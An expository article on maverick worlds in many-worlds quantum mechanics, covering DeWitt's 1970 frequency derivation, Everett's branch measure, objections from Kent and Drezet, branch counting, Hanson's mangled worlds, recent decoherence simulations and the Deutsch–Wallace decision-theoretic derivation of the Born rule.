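# Maverick worlds: quantum branches that defy the Born rule, and whether evidence can support many-worlds theory

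## What maverick worlds are and how many there are

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a maverick world is a branch of the universe in which the recorded results of repeated measurements depart from the statistics that quantum mechanics predicts. The physicist Bryce DeWitt discussed such worlds under that name in 1970. The interpretation's central claim is that every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch. Every possible sequence of results therefore occurs too, including some that look nothing like the predictions. Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether anyone is justified in ignoring these branches, and about whether laboratory statistics can support a theory in which every possible statistic is recorded in some branch.

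### Superposition, weight and branching

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a state, which is mathematically a vector. A state can be a superposition, which is a sum of components that each correspond to a different result of some measurement. *Against Many Worlds* (Adlam and Barandes, 2026) writes a superposition as α|v⟩ + β|w⟩ + …, where |v⟩ and |w⟩ stand for two of the results and the complex numbers α and β are their amplitudes. Under the Born rule, which dates from 1926, the probability of a result equals the squared size of its amplitude, so an amplitude of about 0.949 gives a probability of 0.9. Experimenters have confirmed the rule's consequences many times, in some cases to thirteen decimal places.

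In the textbook account, a measurement collapses the superposition, so one component survives at random and the others vanish. Hugh Everett dropped the collapse in his 1957 Princeton dissertation. In Everettian quantum mechanics, the tradition that grew from his work, the state of the universe always evolves by the deterministic Schrödinger equation. The measuring device and the experimenter become part of the superposition, and each result remains in the state along with a record of it.

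Decoherence explains why the experimenter notices nothing odd. Components of a superposition can interfere, reinforcing or cancelling one another with visible effects. Once they have left different traces in a large environment, such as scattered light, the interference becomes negligible and each component evolves as though it were alone. Such a component is called a branch, or world. Blackshaw and Franklin (2026), in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, report that most Everettians treat branches as higher-level patterns in the quantum state that require no extra physics.

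A branch's weight is the squared size of its amplitude. The term is deliberately neutral about whether weights are probabilities. Weights are never negative and add up to one, as probabilities do, but Adlam and Barandes point out that the distribution of mass in an object can satisfy the same mathematics, and nobody considers it a probability. When all the branches occur, it is not obvious what a weight of 0.9 would be the probability of.

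### A hundred measurements

Suppose an experimenter prepares 100 particles in the same way and measures them one at a time. Each measurement has two results, A with weight 0.9 and B with weight 0.1. There are two possible records after the first measurement, four after the second, and 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, after the last. Each of these sequences is the record in some branch. A sequence's weight is the product of 0.9 for each A and 0.1 for each B.

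In *Less is More*, Brits (2019) counts a world as maverick if the frequency in its record differs from the Born value by more than some chosen positive tolerance. The physics doesn't fix that tolerance. If it is 0.05, the ordinary worlds after 100 measurements are those with 85 to 95 A's. With a tolerance of 0.02, about 40 percent of the total weight is maverick, and with 0.1, less than a tenth of a percent is. The number of measurements matters as much. After ten, only the sequences with exactly nine A's fall within 0.05 of the Born value, and 61 percent of the weight lies outside. Whether a world is maverick therefore depends on the tolerance and the run of measurements, and a world that is maverick after 100 measurements may be ordinary after 10,000.

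With the same tolerance of 0.05 and 100 trials, the sequences with 85 to 95 A's carry about 93.6 percent of the total weight. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ of them, or about 2.4 in every 10 trillion of the 2^100 possible sequences. All the others are maverick. About 96 percent of all sequences contain between 40 and 60 A's, but together these carry only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the total weight. An experimenter who recorded one of them would conclude that A and B were roughly equally likely.

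| Number of A's | Number of sequences | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.000027 |
| 95 | 7.5 × 10⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.034 |
| 90 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.13 |
| 85 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.033 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵³ | 5.2 × 10⁻²⁴ |

Buniy, Hsu and Zee explain in *Discreteness and the origin of probability in quantum mechanics* why counting branches generally gives a different answer from weighing them. Each measurement splits the state in two whatever the weights of the two results, provided neither is zero, so sequences with roughly equal numbers of A's and B's always make up most of the branches. Counting and weighing therefore agree only when the two results have equal weight.

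The top row of the table shows the heaviest single sequence, which has no B's and a weight of 0.9^100, or about 0.000027. It is a maverick because its frequency of A is 1.0, where the Born rule gives 0.9. It is about 3.5 billion times heavier than any one sequence with exactly 90 A's, but those sequences outweigh it as a group because there are 17 trillion of them. Maverick worlds therefore have a small total weight, even though a single one can be heavier than any ordinary world. A rule that discarded individual branches for being too light would remove every ordinary branch before it reached the all-A one.

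These figures count sequences of results, which are not quite the same as branches. Two branches can contain the same recorded results but differ in the path of a stray photon, and decoherence doesn't define exactly when one branch becomes two. As Adlam and Barandes note, Everettians such as David Wallace readily accept that the number of branches has no well-defined value. The number of sequences is well defined, though, and is enough to establish that nearly all possible records are maverick. Whether that should affect anyone's expectations is a separate question.

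### DeWitt's derivation of 1970

In *Quantum mechanics and reality*, published in the magazine *Physics Today*, DeWitt (1970) tried to show that the familiar statistics follow from the mathematics alone. He called the view EWG, after Everett, Everett's supervisor John Wheeler, and DeWitt's doctoral student R. Neill Graham.

The argument begins with an apparatus that measures N systems, all in the same state, and stores each result in its memory. The final state is a sum over all possible memory sequences, exactly as in the example above. DeWitt gives the amplitudes no interpretation at this stage. He defines a relative-frequency function, which is simply the number of times a result s appears in a sequence, divided by N. Then he defines a measure of how far the whole sequence strays from a given set of weights:

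D = Σ [f(s) − w(s)]²

Here f(s) is the relative frequency of result s, and the sum runs over the possible results. He chooses the squared amplitudes as the w's. With two results, D reduces to 2(f − 0.9)², where f is the fraction of A's. D is 0.02 for the all-A sequence and 0.32 for a half-and-half sequence.

DeWitt then sets a small positive threshold, ε, and calls a sequence "first random" if D is less than ε and "non-first-random" otherwise. A threshold just above 0.005 reproduces the band from 85 to 95. The term includes "first" because matching frequencies is only the first of many tests of randomness. A sequence of ninety A's followed by ten B's passes this test but would fail a test for patterns.

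DeWitt then removes every non-first-random sequence from the state and compares the result with the original. The difference between the two vectors is the part he removed, and the square of its norm, or length, is the total weight of the removed sequences. His theorem is that this norm goes to zero as N goes to infinity, for any ε above zero. (For the proof, the article cites a lecture he had published in 1968.) A similar result holds if one also removes the sequences that fail any finite combination of the further tests. In Hilbert space, the space of quantum states, a vector of zero norm is the zero vector, so the removed sequences contribute nothing in the limit. DeWitt concluded that the conventional probability interpretation "emerges from the formalism itself."

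How quickly does the removed part shrink? Caves and Schack, in *Properties of the frequency operator do not imply the quantum probability postulate*, work out the squared deviation of the frequency from its Born value p, averaged over sequences by weight. It comes to p(1−p)/N. Every maverick sequence contributes to that average at least its own weight times δ², where δ is the tolerance. The total weight of the mavericks therefore cannot exceed

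p(1−p)/(Nδ²).

This is Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, but Brits stresses that it is a fact about sums of squared amplitudes and doesn't require a probabilistic reading. For p = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.36 at 100 trials, well above the actual weight of 0.064. It falls to 0.0036 at 10,000 trials and 0.000036 at a million. A sharper bound that Brits also uses, 2e^(−2Nδ²), puts the maverick weight below 4 × 10⁻²² at 10,000 trials.

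That is tiny but not zero, and the step that deletes the mavericks requires zero, which would take infinitely many measurements. Nobody performs that many. Buniy and colleagues argue that the number of results any branch can contain is limited, because the region in causal contact with us is finite and there is a smallest meaningful length. This seems not to have troubled DeWitt. In his reply to critics in Physics Today's *Quantum-mechanics debate* (1971), he said that the number of worlds is finite if the universe is, and, on another point, that none of us has ever seen an infinite gas.

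The infinite case is not a smooth limit of the finite one. As N grows with p at 0.9, the mavericks' share of the weight falls toward zero while their share of the sequences rises toward one. Brits accepts the limit argument and concludes from it that the universe must be infinite, but concedes that mavericks are the majority at every finite N and disappear only at infinity. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) raises a further difficulty. The weight of each individual sequence also tends to zero, so discarding whatever vanishes in the limit would discard every branch. Even the combined weight of the sequences with a frequency of exactly 0.9 shrinks toward zero, from 13 percent at 100 trials to about 1.3 percent at 10,000. DeWitt's theorem works because he groups sequences into a band of nearly correct frequencies before taking the limit.

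Two other physicists, Hartle and Graham, reached the same limit at about the same time. In *Quantum Mechanics of Individual Systems*, Hartle (1968) treated an infinite collection of systems as one big system and asked whether the frequency of a given result is definite, meaning that the theory predicts its value with certainty. For N systems, the frequency misses being definite by an amount whose square is p(1−p)/N, where p is the result's squared amplitude. For infinitely many, the frequency is definite and equals p. In a footnote, Hartle credits Graham with substantially the same analysis, done independently for a dissertation at the University of North Carolina.

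In Graham's two-stage version, an apparatus first measures the relative frequency in a collection of systems, and an observer then reads the apparatus. According to Blackshaw and Franklin, Graham thought this improved on Everett's approach, which used squared amplitude to say what holds for almost all observers, because he saw no clear physical meaning in Everett's measure. However, Saunders observes in *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability* that Graham's 1973 rule, based on relative frequencies, contradicts the Born rule.

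Caves and Schack doubt that going to infinity helps, even in principle. Defining the frequency for an infinite collection requires choosing a measure over infinite sequences of results. The squared-amplitude measure yields the Born value, and other measures yield other values. On their analysis, the limit therefore yields the probability rule already assumed in choosing the measure.

### DeWitt's own objection

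DeWitt anticipated this kind of problem. In the section after the derivation, headed "Maverick worlds," he says an alert reader may object that the argument is circular. It aims to derive the probabilities that physicists find in sequences of observations, but it relies on the measure of a subspace in Hilbert space, which DeWitt himself calls a nonphysical probability concept. That measure involves many components of the superposition at once, and so many worlds that are supposed to be undetectable from one another. An experimenter whose notebook shows 50 A's and 50 B's can't tell from it that the branch has a small measure.

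In his reply, he says that problems like this have come up often in the history of probability theory, and he concedes that EWG do not in the end exclude anything: "All the worlds are there, even those in which everything goes wrong." A few lines earlier, he had written that each automaton in the superposition sees the familiar statistical laws at work. That could be true in the infinite limit, but it is false in a universe with finitely many measurements, where his later statement is accurate.

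DeWitt then compares the case with ordinary statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat by the motion of very many particles. The theory allows heat to sometimes flow from cold bodies to hot ones, given the right initial conditions, and physicists do not reject it for that reason. The comparison is partly fair, because in both cases the exceptions are negligible only by a measure that the theorist has to supply. But a gas has only one history, so its exceptional histories almost certainly never happen, whereas the maverick branches do happen and some contain observers, unless, as DeWitt goes on to speculate, life fails to evolve there or the branches are missing altogether. The comparison also fits awkwardly with his view, stated earlier in the article, that probability in statistical mechanics measures our ignorance while chance in quantum mechanics is absolute.

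In the Physics Today exchange, Leslie Ballentine, one of the critics, also noticed the measure. He described DeWitt's mathematics as a derivation of the usual probability assumption "from an assumed measure in Hilbert space." DeWitt admitted in his reply that he had somewhat overstated the case when he implied a rigorous proof that the formalism yields its own interpretation. But he thought the missing piece was a fully symbolic version of the proof, and he did not return to the question of where the measure comes from.

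Some later papers credit the term to Everett. Buniy and colleagues write that he called these branches "maverick worlds," and Hsu (2015), in *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics*, says he defined "maverick branches." The first attribution is hard to reconcile with *Typical Worlds* (2019), which reports that Everett did not refer to branches as worlds in his written work. DeWitt did use the phrase "maverick worlds" in his article and again in the 1971 reply, where he allowed for "possibly a few maverick worlds." He and Graham then edited *The Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (1973), by Everett, Wheeler and colleagues. According to its preface, the usual statistical laws hold in "most" worlds. "Few" and "most" are correct if worlds are measured by weight, but if we instead count the possible sequences for the hundred measurements above, most are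 maverick.

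## Ways to set maverick worlds aside: small weight, observer selection and physical absence

A maverick world's small weight would be a good reason to ignore it if weight measured how likely anyone was to be there. Everettians can't simply assume that it does, because that is more or less the Born rule. Some have tried to derive this link from the structure of the theory. Others have instead proposed that nobody survives in maverick worlds to record anything, or that the theory doesn't contain such worlds.

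### Everett's measure

Everett argued for using weight thirteen years before DeWitt's article. In *"Relative State" Formulation of Quantum Mechanics* (1957), he looked for a measure over branches that would let him say what holds in almost all of them. He assumed that a branch's measure is a positive number that depends only on its amplitude. Changing the amplitude's phase, its direction in the complex plane, does not change the branch, so only the amplitude's size can matter. He then required a branch's measure to equal the sum of the measures of the branches it splits into.

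Only one measure meets these conditions. Suppose a branch of amplitude a splits into branches of amplitudes a₁ and a₂. The Schrödinger equation preserves the length of the state, so |a|² = |a₁|² + |a₂|². If g is the measure, written as a function of squared size, Everett's requirement becomes

g(|a₁|² + |a₂|²) = g(|a₁|²) + g(|a₂|²).

The only positive functions that satisfy this for all amplitudes multiply the squared amplitude by a constant. If the total is to be one, the measure is the squared amplitude, which is the branch weight. In the 0.9 and 0.1 example, the two amplitudes have sizes of about 0.949 and 0.316. Their squares add up to 1, but the sizes add up to about 1.26 and their fourth powers to 0.82, so the total would grow with every measurement if the measure were the size, and shrink if it were the fourth power.

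This argument depends heavily on the assumption that only amplitude matters. A rule that gave each of the two new branches half of the parent's measure would also satisfy the sum requirement. Everett's conditions exclude this rule because it ignores amplitude, but a defender of branch counting would want it to. *Typical Worlds* argues more generally that Everett's theory needs significant auxiliary assumptions, and that his account of the statistics depends on a particular notion of typicality.

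Everett defended his choice by comparing it with classical statistical mechanics. In that field, physicists measure a set of possible states by its volume in phase space, the space of all positions and momenta the particles could have. The laws of motion preserve this volume, and physicists use it to say that almost all states of a gas behave in the familiar way. Squared amplitude plays a similar role in quantum mechanics, because the total weight of a branch's descendants never changes. Measured by squared amplitude, almost all long sequences of results have frequencies close to the Born values.

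### Does small measure mean negligible?

Kent (1990), in *Against Many-Worlds Interpretations*, accepts the mathematics but denies that anything about physics follows from it. He considers one particle and a device that measures its spin, with weights of 2/3 for "up" and 1/3 for "down". He argues that the 2/3 can't be the chance that the "up" branch becomes real, because both branches are real. It also can't be the proportion of worlds with that result, because there are only two worlds and one of them has it. Everett's basic assumptions cover the state and how it evolves, and they give the measure no physical role. On Kent's view, even a component with a measure of exactly zero can't be dismissed as irrelevant without a further assumption.

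He also finds the appeal to statistical mechanics unconvincing. He doubts that the two cases are alike. If they were, he says, that would be a reason to think statistical physics has poor foundations, and it wouldn't rescue many-worlds theory.

Kent does describe a theory in which the measure would have a meaning. It has a continuum of worlds at each moment, labelled by the numbers from 0 to 1, and a result with weight 2/3 occurs in two-thirds of that range. He thinks it might fit the known experiments, but he rejects it. Its basic laws would have to refer to measuring devices, which are complicated objects with no precise definition. The worlds at one moment would also have no real connection with those at the next, so an observer's memories need not record anything that happened to that observer. He adds that the theory seems impossible to reconcile with special relativity.

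Drezet (2021), in *Collapse of the many-worlds interpretation*, starts from how probabilities are used in practice. By the law of large numbers, frequencies will probably be close to probabilities, so the law can't explain what "probably" means. To avoid this circularity, Drezet adopts a strong form of Cournot's principle, that events of extremely small probability never happen. He multiplies the number of atoms in the observable universe by its age in units of the Planck time to estimate that it has room for about 10¹⁴³ trials, and assumes that anything less probable than one in 10¹⁴³ won't occur. With the tolerance of 0.05 used earlier, the total weight of the mavericks is certain to be below one in 10¹⁴³ after 66,000 measurements.

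In a single-history theory, one can add this principle as a fact about the universe, for instance by attributing it to the initial conditions. One can't add it to many-worlds theory, because the Schrödinger equation makes all those sequences occur. Drezet concludes that Everettians aren't justified in using the ordinary notion of typicality.

Defenders reply that single-world theories face the same difficulty. In a passage Drezet quotes, Saunders says that people in anomalous branches will draw false conclusions about quantum mechanics, as would people in an anomalous stretch of a single history, and that "they will simply be unlucky." The philosopher Kelvin McQueen and the physicist Lev Vaidman point out that a theory with collapse is logically consistent with any string of results.

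I think the defenders are right that Drezet's principle is too strong.

A physicist can consider a result very unlikely without believing that it never happens, and in a large enough single universe some laboratory will get a freak run of results. But calling observers in maverick worlds unlucky doesn't answer Kent, because it means that something improbable happened to them and so assumes that low weight means low probability. McQueen and Vaidman openly add an assumption, postulating that the probability of finding oneself in a world equals its squared amplitude. Low weight is then a reason to discount a branch, though that reason comes from the postulate rather than from the theorem about typical sequences. Deutsch and Wallace use decision theory to try to derive the same weighting from principles of rational choice.

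### Counting branches

Branch counting makes mavericks the norm, as the hundred-measurement example showed. Everettians usually answer that branches have no definite number. One reason is that interference fades gradually and, in many models, levels off at a small value above zero. The number also depends on how finely one describes the world. Someone who records a pointer's position to the nearest millimetre counts fewer branches than someone who records it to the nearest micrometre.

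The uncertainty about the number can be very large, because counting the histories that approximately decohere can give a very different total from counting those that leave reliable records. *Approximate Decoherence, Recoherence and Records in Isolated Quantum Systems* (Strasberg, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) compares the two counts. Any two histories may be easy to tell apart, but the small chances of confusing them add up when there are many. For a broad class of random-looking histories, once their number reaches a certain threshold, even the best measurement would on average identify the right one no more than about 85 percent of the time. That threshold can be tiny compared with the dimension of the state space (the number of mutually perpendicular directions it has).

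The economist Robin Hanson thinks critics make too much of this. In *When Worlds Collide* (Hanson, 2003), a summary for general readers, he points out that entropy is also a count of states that depends on how finely one describes a system, yet physicists use it to make dependable predictions. He argues that most worlds have nearly equal frequencies of each result however one draws the boundaries between them. That holds if later branching is unrelated to the result. But if result A switched on a device that caused ten further two-way splits, and B didn't, there would be 1,024 A branches for every B branch.

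Saunders proposed a different way of counting in 2021. The state can be divided up in many ways, so he cuts it into pieces of equal weight and counts those. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, nine of every ten pieces contain result A, so the count agrees with the Born rule and mavericks become a minority in a long run. He compares this to the way Ludwig Boltzmann counted equally sized cells in his theory of gases. The ratios don't depend on how small the pieces are, which is an advantage over counting one branch per result. But someone who doubts that weight matters has no obvious reason to count pieces of equal weight.

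Graham had earlier hoped to get the right ratios by counting the many possible states of a realistic measuring device. Kent objects that the same device would then need to produce worlds in a 2 to 1 ratio for one particle and in another ratio for a particle prepared differently, and that nothing in Graham's assumptions about the device would make it do so.

### Are there observers in maverick worlds?

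If maverick worlds had no observers, there would be no observations in them to discount. DeWitt suggests that life might fail to evolve in branches where the universe "makes a habit of misbehaving." This is plausible for worlds in which the statistics go wrong everywhere. Life depends on chemical reactions and a steady supply of energy from a star, and both require enormous numbers of quantum events to occur in the usual proportions.

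DeWitt's suggestion doesn't remove worlds that deviate from the Born rule in only one laboratory. Suppose the experimenter with the hundred particles gets 50 A's. Life evolved on that planet billions of years earlier, in a history that all the branches share, and the experimenter's body continues to work normally. Only the recorded results are strange, so the suggestion removes none of the maverick sequences in this example. McQueen and Vaidman add that people in a world with very different natural processes probably couldn't construct a reasonable theory of it, but this also applies only where the deviations are widespread.

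*When Worlds Collide* (Hanson 2001), the technical paper behind the later summary, proposes a mechanism that could cover the local cases. Decoherence leaves a little interference between branches, and a very light branch can be smaller than this interference. Let δ be the light branch's amplitude divided by that of a heavy one, and let ε measure the interference left between them. In the equations for the two branches, the heavy branch's own term has size 1, the light branch's has size δ², and the terms linking them have size εδ. If δ is 10⁻¹² and ε is 10⁻¹⁰, each linking term is a hundred times larger than the light branch's own term. Hanson conjectures that the heavy branch then largely determines what happens in the light one, so that observers in the light branch either cease to exist or end up with memories of the heavy branch's results. He calls such light branches mangled worlds.

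Hanson argues that, besides the recorded measurements, thousands of background decoherence events split each recorded sequence into a huge number of branches with very different weights. This is his answer to the objection that a cutoff on weight would pick out the wrong branches, since the all-A sequence is the heaviest. He conjectures that the cutoff lies near the weight at which heavier and lighter branches each hold half of the total weight. In that region, the number of branches heavier than m is roughly proportional to 1/m.

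This is enough to recover the Born rule by counting. Suppose the cutoff is m and a measurement has outcomes A and B with weights 0.9 and 0.1. An A branch survives only if its parent was heavier than m/0.9, and a B branch only if its parent was heavier than 10m. The numbers of parents above these two thresholds are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, so nine A branches survive for every B branch. Some descendants of the all-A sequence also survive, but they are a small fraction of the total.

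Hanson works through a case with 100 recorded measurements, a weight of 0.7 for one result, and 10,000 background events. In this case, the cutoff could lie anywhere within a range spanning a factor of 10¹⁸⁵, and most surviving worlds would still record that result with a frequency between 0.65 and 0.75.

The cutoff does need to be in roughly the right place, which Hanson offers as a conjecture for theorists to check. He also has to assume that mangling is sudden. Most surviving branches would be close to the cutoff, so if mangling were gradual, most observers would presumably notice something happening to their world. The rate of background events raises another problem. Branches that split less often stay heavier, so outcomes that lead to slow decoherence should eventually account for nearly all the survivors. Hanson accepts that observers should therefore find the physical systems around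 them decohering about as slowly as possible, but he hasn't worked out what that would look like. These are serious gaps, though calculations with ordinary quantum mechanics could at least refute his proposal.

### Are maverick worlds there at all?

DeWitt also suggests that maverick worlds "are simply absent from the grand superposition." If space is finite and closed, he reasons, the state of the universe has only a finite number of branches and may lack the fine structure to include them. But finiteness alone doesn't rule them out, since a universe with 2^100 branches has room for every sequence of results from a hundred two-outcome measurements. DeWitt would need to explain why the missing branches are the maverick ones.

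Buniy and colleagues try to supply one by supposing that quantum states are discrete. Amplitudes can then take only certain values, and two states closer together than some tiny distance ε are physically the same. They motivate this with gravity. If there is a smallest meaningful length, nobody can set the angle of a measuring device with perfect precision, so nobody can prepare a particle's spin that precisely either. For N particles, the smallest meaningful difference between states grows to about √N × ε. They assume that any maverick part of the state smaller than this can be dropped.

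The mavericks that remain then deviate too little from the Born rule to notice. In their example, ε is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and N is 10¹⁶⁰. The largest remaining deviation from the Born value is about ten standard deviations, but with so many results a standard deviation is only around 10⁻⁸⁰. An experimenter would have to examine more than 10¹⁵⁸ results to detect the deviation.

Like DeWitt's theorem, this works only if one drops the mavericks as a group, because a threshold applied to each sequence separately would remove the ordinary ones before the all-A one. Buniy and colleagues could reply that removing all the mavericks leaves a state too close to the original to count as different. But removing an equally light group of ordinary branches would leave a state just as close. And if the two states are the same, it is unclear why the version without mavericks is the correct description.

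In *Shearing Off the Tree*, first circulated in 2023, Strasberg and Schindler (2026) keep the Schrödinger equation unchanged and ask whether all the sequences actually decohere. They simulated an isolated system with one property that can be 0 or 1, using a state space of dimension 250 or 25,000, and followed it through histories of 25 and 250 steps. The system had time to settle between steps, so each step resembled a fresh trial. Because there are far too many 250-step histories to examine one by one, they grouped histories by their number of 1's and calculated how strongly each group overlapped with any other. A group whose overlap is near zero has decohered and can leave a stable record, whereas a group whose overlap is near one can't.

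They first gave the two values equal weight. After 25 steps there was no clear pattern. After 250 steps, groups near the Born value of 125 ones overlapped little with the rest, while groups far from it overlapped almost as much as possible. In the larger state space, interference began to rise about one standard deviation from the Born value, or about eight ones either way. With a 20/80 split, the pattern was already visible after 25 steps. Enlarging the state space didn't always reduce the mavericks' interference, and sometimes increased it.

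The pattern depends on the system changing slowly. When Strasberg and Schindler moderately strengthened the coupling between the two halves of the state space, the results still looked broadly similar. At very strong coupling, interference no longer followed any recognisable physical pattern, and successive steps stopped behaving like independent trials.

By the definition used here, components that interfere strongly aren't branches, so most maverick worlds never form in this model. But it is hard to see how that carries over to a laboratory. About a third of the total weight lies more than one standard deviation from the Born value, and real experiments record results at least two standard deviations out about one time in twenty. The model also has at most 25,000 perpendicular directions for 2^250 possible histories, far too few to give each history a perfectly distinct record. A memory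 made of just 100 two-state cells has 2^100 such directions, enough to do this for every sequence of a hundred two-outcome results. Strasberg and Schindler are unsure whether their result could explain the Born rule in general: "We are sceptical, but we do not know!"

In January 2026, Strasberg and colleagues extended the simulation to state spaces of up to 60,000 dimensions and histories of up to 200 steps. This time they started the system in a state of definite energy and used steps short enough that each result partly depended on the one before. Histories with maverick frequencies again interfered strongly. The researchers report similar behaviour in a chain of interacting spins, which is more realistic than their random model. They note the resemblance to Hanson's mangled worlds, but they haven't shown that heavy branches destroy or overwrite observers in light ones.

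Physicists normally treat a small overlap as negligible because the Born rule turns it into a small probability, so an explanation of the Born rule that relies on small overlaps may be circular. Strasberg and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They suggest that interpreting an overlap geometrically, as the angle between two states, might avoid the circularity, but they still regard the derivation of the Born rule as an open problem.

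## Why a rational agent would discount maverick worlds

Someone who knows that a measurement will leave successors in several branches must still decide what to do beforehand, and the decision may be better for some successors than for others. Deutsch and Wallace therefore ask how much a branch should count in a choice instead of how probable it is. If the only rational policy is to count branches in proportion to their weight, then weight plays the role that probability plays in ordinary decisions, and maverick worlds count for little because they have little weight. Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, took this role in decisions to be what a statement of probability effectively means.

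### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch considers a game whose payoff depends on the result of a quantum measurement. The game's value is the fixed payoff that a player would accept in its place. He measures payoffs by their utility, or how much the player wants them, and assumes that two separate payoffs are worth the same as their sum. He also assumes that the value of playing and the value of being the banker, who pays whatever the player receives, add up to zero.

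Let V be the value of a ticket that pays 1 if the result is A and nothing if it is B, where A and B have equal amplitudes. If the player also has to pay 1 whatever happens, the payoffs become 0 for A and −1 for B, and the value becomes V − 1. The banker who pays out on the original ticket gets −1 for A and 0 for B, which is worth −V. These two positions differ only in which result goes with which payoff. Because the amplitudes are equal, swapping the results doesn't change the value, so V − 1 = −V and V = 1/2.

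The rule extends to four equal results, then eight, by replacing each result with another two-way game. The rule for three follows from the rule for four. If a game with three equal results is worth v, adding a fourth equal result that pays v makes a larger game that must also be worth v, since both its parts are. The rule for four results then gives v = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + v)/4, where the x's are the original payoffs, so v is their average.

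Suppose that A has weight 2/3 and B has weight 1/3. Deutsch splits the heavier branch by linking the measured particle to a second system, which enters an equal superposition of two states if the result is A and stays in one state if the result is B. This gives three branches, each with weight 1/3. He then adds a side payment of, say, 0.1 in one A branch and −0.1 in the other. This makes all the payoffs different, as his rule requires, without changing the value of the game. The payoffs are 1.1, 0.9 and 0, so the ticket is worth their average, 2/3. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the same method gives nine A branches and one B branch, and the ticket is worth 0.9.

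Deutsch called this deriving "a 'tends to' from a 'does'". In the same year, Barnum, Caves and colleagues objected in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (1999) that his derivation contained hidden probabilistic assumptions. Wallace later identified a tacit assumption that he named measurement neutrality. It holds that a rational agent doesn't care how a measurement is carried out, as long as the state, the quantity measured and the payoffs are the same. The assumption doesn't mention probability, but a branch counter has a reason to reject it. They can agree that the ticket is worth 2/3 when the second system produces three branches, but they will value the same ticket at 1/2 if the experimenter measures the particle directly and produces only two.

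### Wallace's theorem

Wallace (2009) derives measurement neutrality from other axioms in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*. His agent believes Everettian quantum mechanics, knows the quantum state, and chooses between acts. Each act combines a preparation, a measurement and some payments. Several axioms specify which acts are available. The agent can arrange branches of any weights, give any reward to all successors, and erase the record of a result after the payment. The others restrict the agent's preferences.

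| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ordering | An agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. |
| Diachronic consistency | If the successors on every branch will prefer one follow-up act to another, the agent prefers it beforehand. |
| Macrostate indifference | The agent ignores microscopic differences within a single large-scale state of affairs. |
| Branching indifference | The agent doesn't mind extra branching that leaves every successor's reward unchanged. |
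| State supervenience | Preferences depend only on the physical state that an act produces, however one describes the act. |
| Continuity | Sufficiently small changes to two acts don't reverse a preference between them. |

According to the Deutsch–Wallace theorem, an agent who satisfies these axioms must rank acts by their average utility, with each branch counted in proportion to its weight.

The proof again begins with equal weights. Suppose one ticket pays on A and another pays on B. After the payment, the successors erase any record of the result and keep only the reward. Both tickets then lead to the same physical state, so state supervenience requires the agent to value them equally. The successors don't mind the erasure, so diachronic consistency requires the agent to value the original tickets equally too. The proof then handles unequal weights by splitting the heavier branches, much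 as Deutsch's argument does.

The axiom of branching indifference, together with diachronic consistency, rules out branch counting. If a two-result measurement gives a reward of utility r on one branch, a branch counter values it at r/2. If the successor who receives the reward then makes another two-result measurement that affects nobody's reward, two of the three branches contain the reward, so the branch counter's valuation rises to 2r/3. But the successor has no reason to care whether the second measurement happens, and by diachronic consistency neither does the original agent.

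Wallace defends branching indifference on practical grounds. Branching happens constantly, nobody can control it, and there is no definite number of branches, so nobody could act on a preference about branching. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof* raises two objections to this defence.

*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) points out that the formal axiom doesn't mention branching, and that the proof also applies it to erasures, where the reason for indifference is less clear. Even if branches can't be counted, the Born rule may not be the only alternative to counting them.

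### Caring about successors

Decision theory normally deals with uncertainty, but Wallace's agent knows that every result will occur. In *Everettian Rationality*, his 2003 defence of Deutsch, Wallace needed the premise that an agent can still regard branching as uncertain. Saunders had argued for this by elimination. A person about to split into one successor who sees A and another who sees B shouldn't expect oblivion and can't expect to see both results at once, so the person must expect to see one of them without knowing which.

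Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, rejects this argument. In her view, people can be uncertain only about a fact they don't know, and here there is no such fact. One successor will see A and the other B, and both are continuations of the same person. A successor who hasn't yet looked at the result can be uncertain about which branch they are in, which philosophers call self-locating uncertainty. Everettians disagree about whether there is uncertainty before the measurement, as Kent notes in *One world versus many* (2009).

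Greaves bases decisions on concern for one's successors instead. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, she holds that caring about one's own future means caring about later people who are connected to oneself in the right way, such as by memory and causation. Someone with many successors cares about all of them and must weigh their interests against one another. Greaves's caring measure is the share of concern that each branch receives, and using it leaves the mathematics of decision theory unchanged. If the measure follows the Born rule, successors who see A receive 0.9 of the concern and those who see B receive 0.1.

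Dropping uncertainty makes measurement neutrality harder to defend, because someone who cares about their successors might well care how many there are. Greaves replies that branch counting is incoherent because branches have no definite number, but she doesn't think the theorem compels a doubter to accept the Born rule. She would accept caring about branches in proportion to their weight as a basic principle of rationality. She compares it to ordinary self-interest, which also seems reasonable even though no argument forces people to care about their own futures. On this view, the theorem serves to show that the principle is coherent. Her criticism concerns the earlier proofs, which rely on measurement neutrality, but Wallace's later proof relies on branching indifference in much the same way.

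### A hundred tickets

Suppose the experimenter with the hundred particles can buy a ticket before each measurement. Each ticket costs 0.85 and pays 1 if the result is A, which has weight 0.9. If utility is proportional to money, each ticket is worth 0.9, so the experimenter should buy all hundred. The weighted average total profit is 5.

The tickets cost 85 in total, so the buyer loses money in every sequence with 84 or fewer A's. Those sequences have about 4 percent of the weight. The buyer breaks even on another 3.3 percent and profits on the remaining 92.7 percent. If every sequence counts equally, the buyer loses in all but about 2.4 of every 10 trillion sequences, and the average result is a loss of 35. A branch counter would pay at most 0.5 for a ticket.

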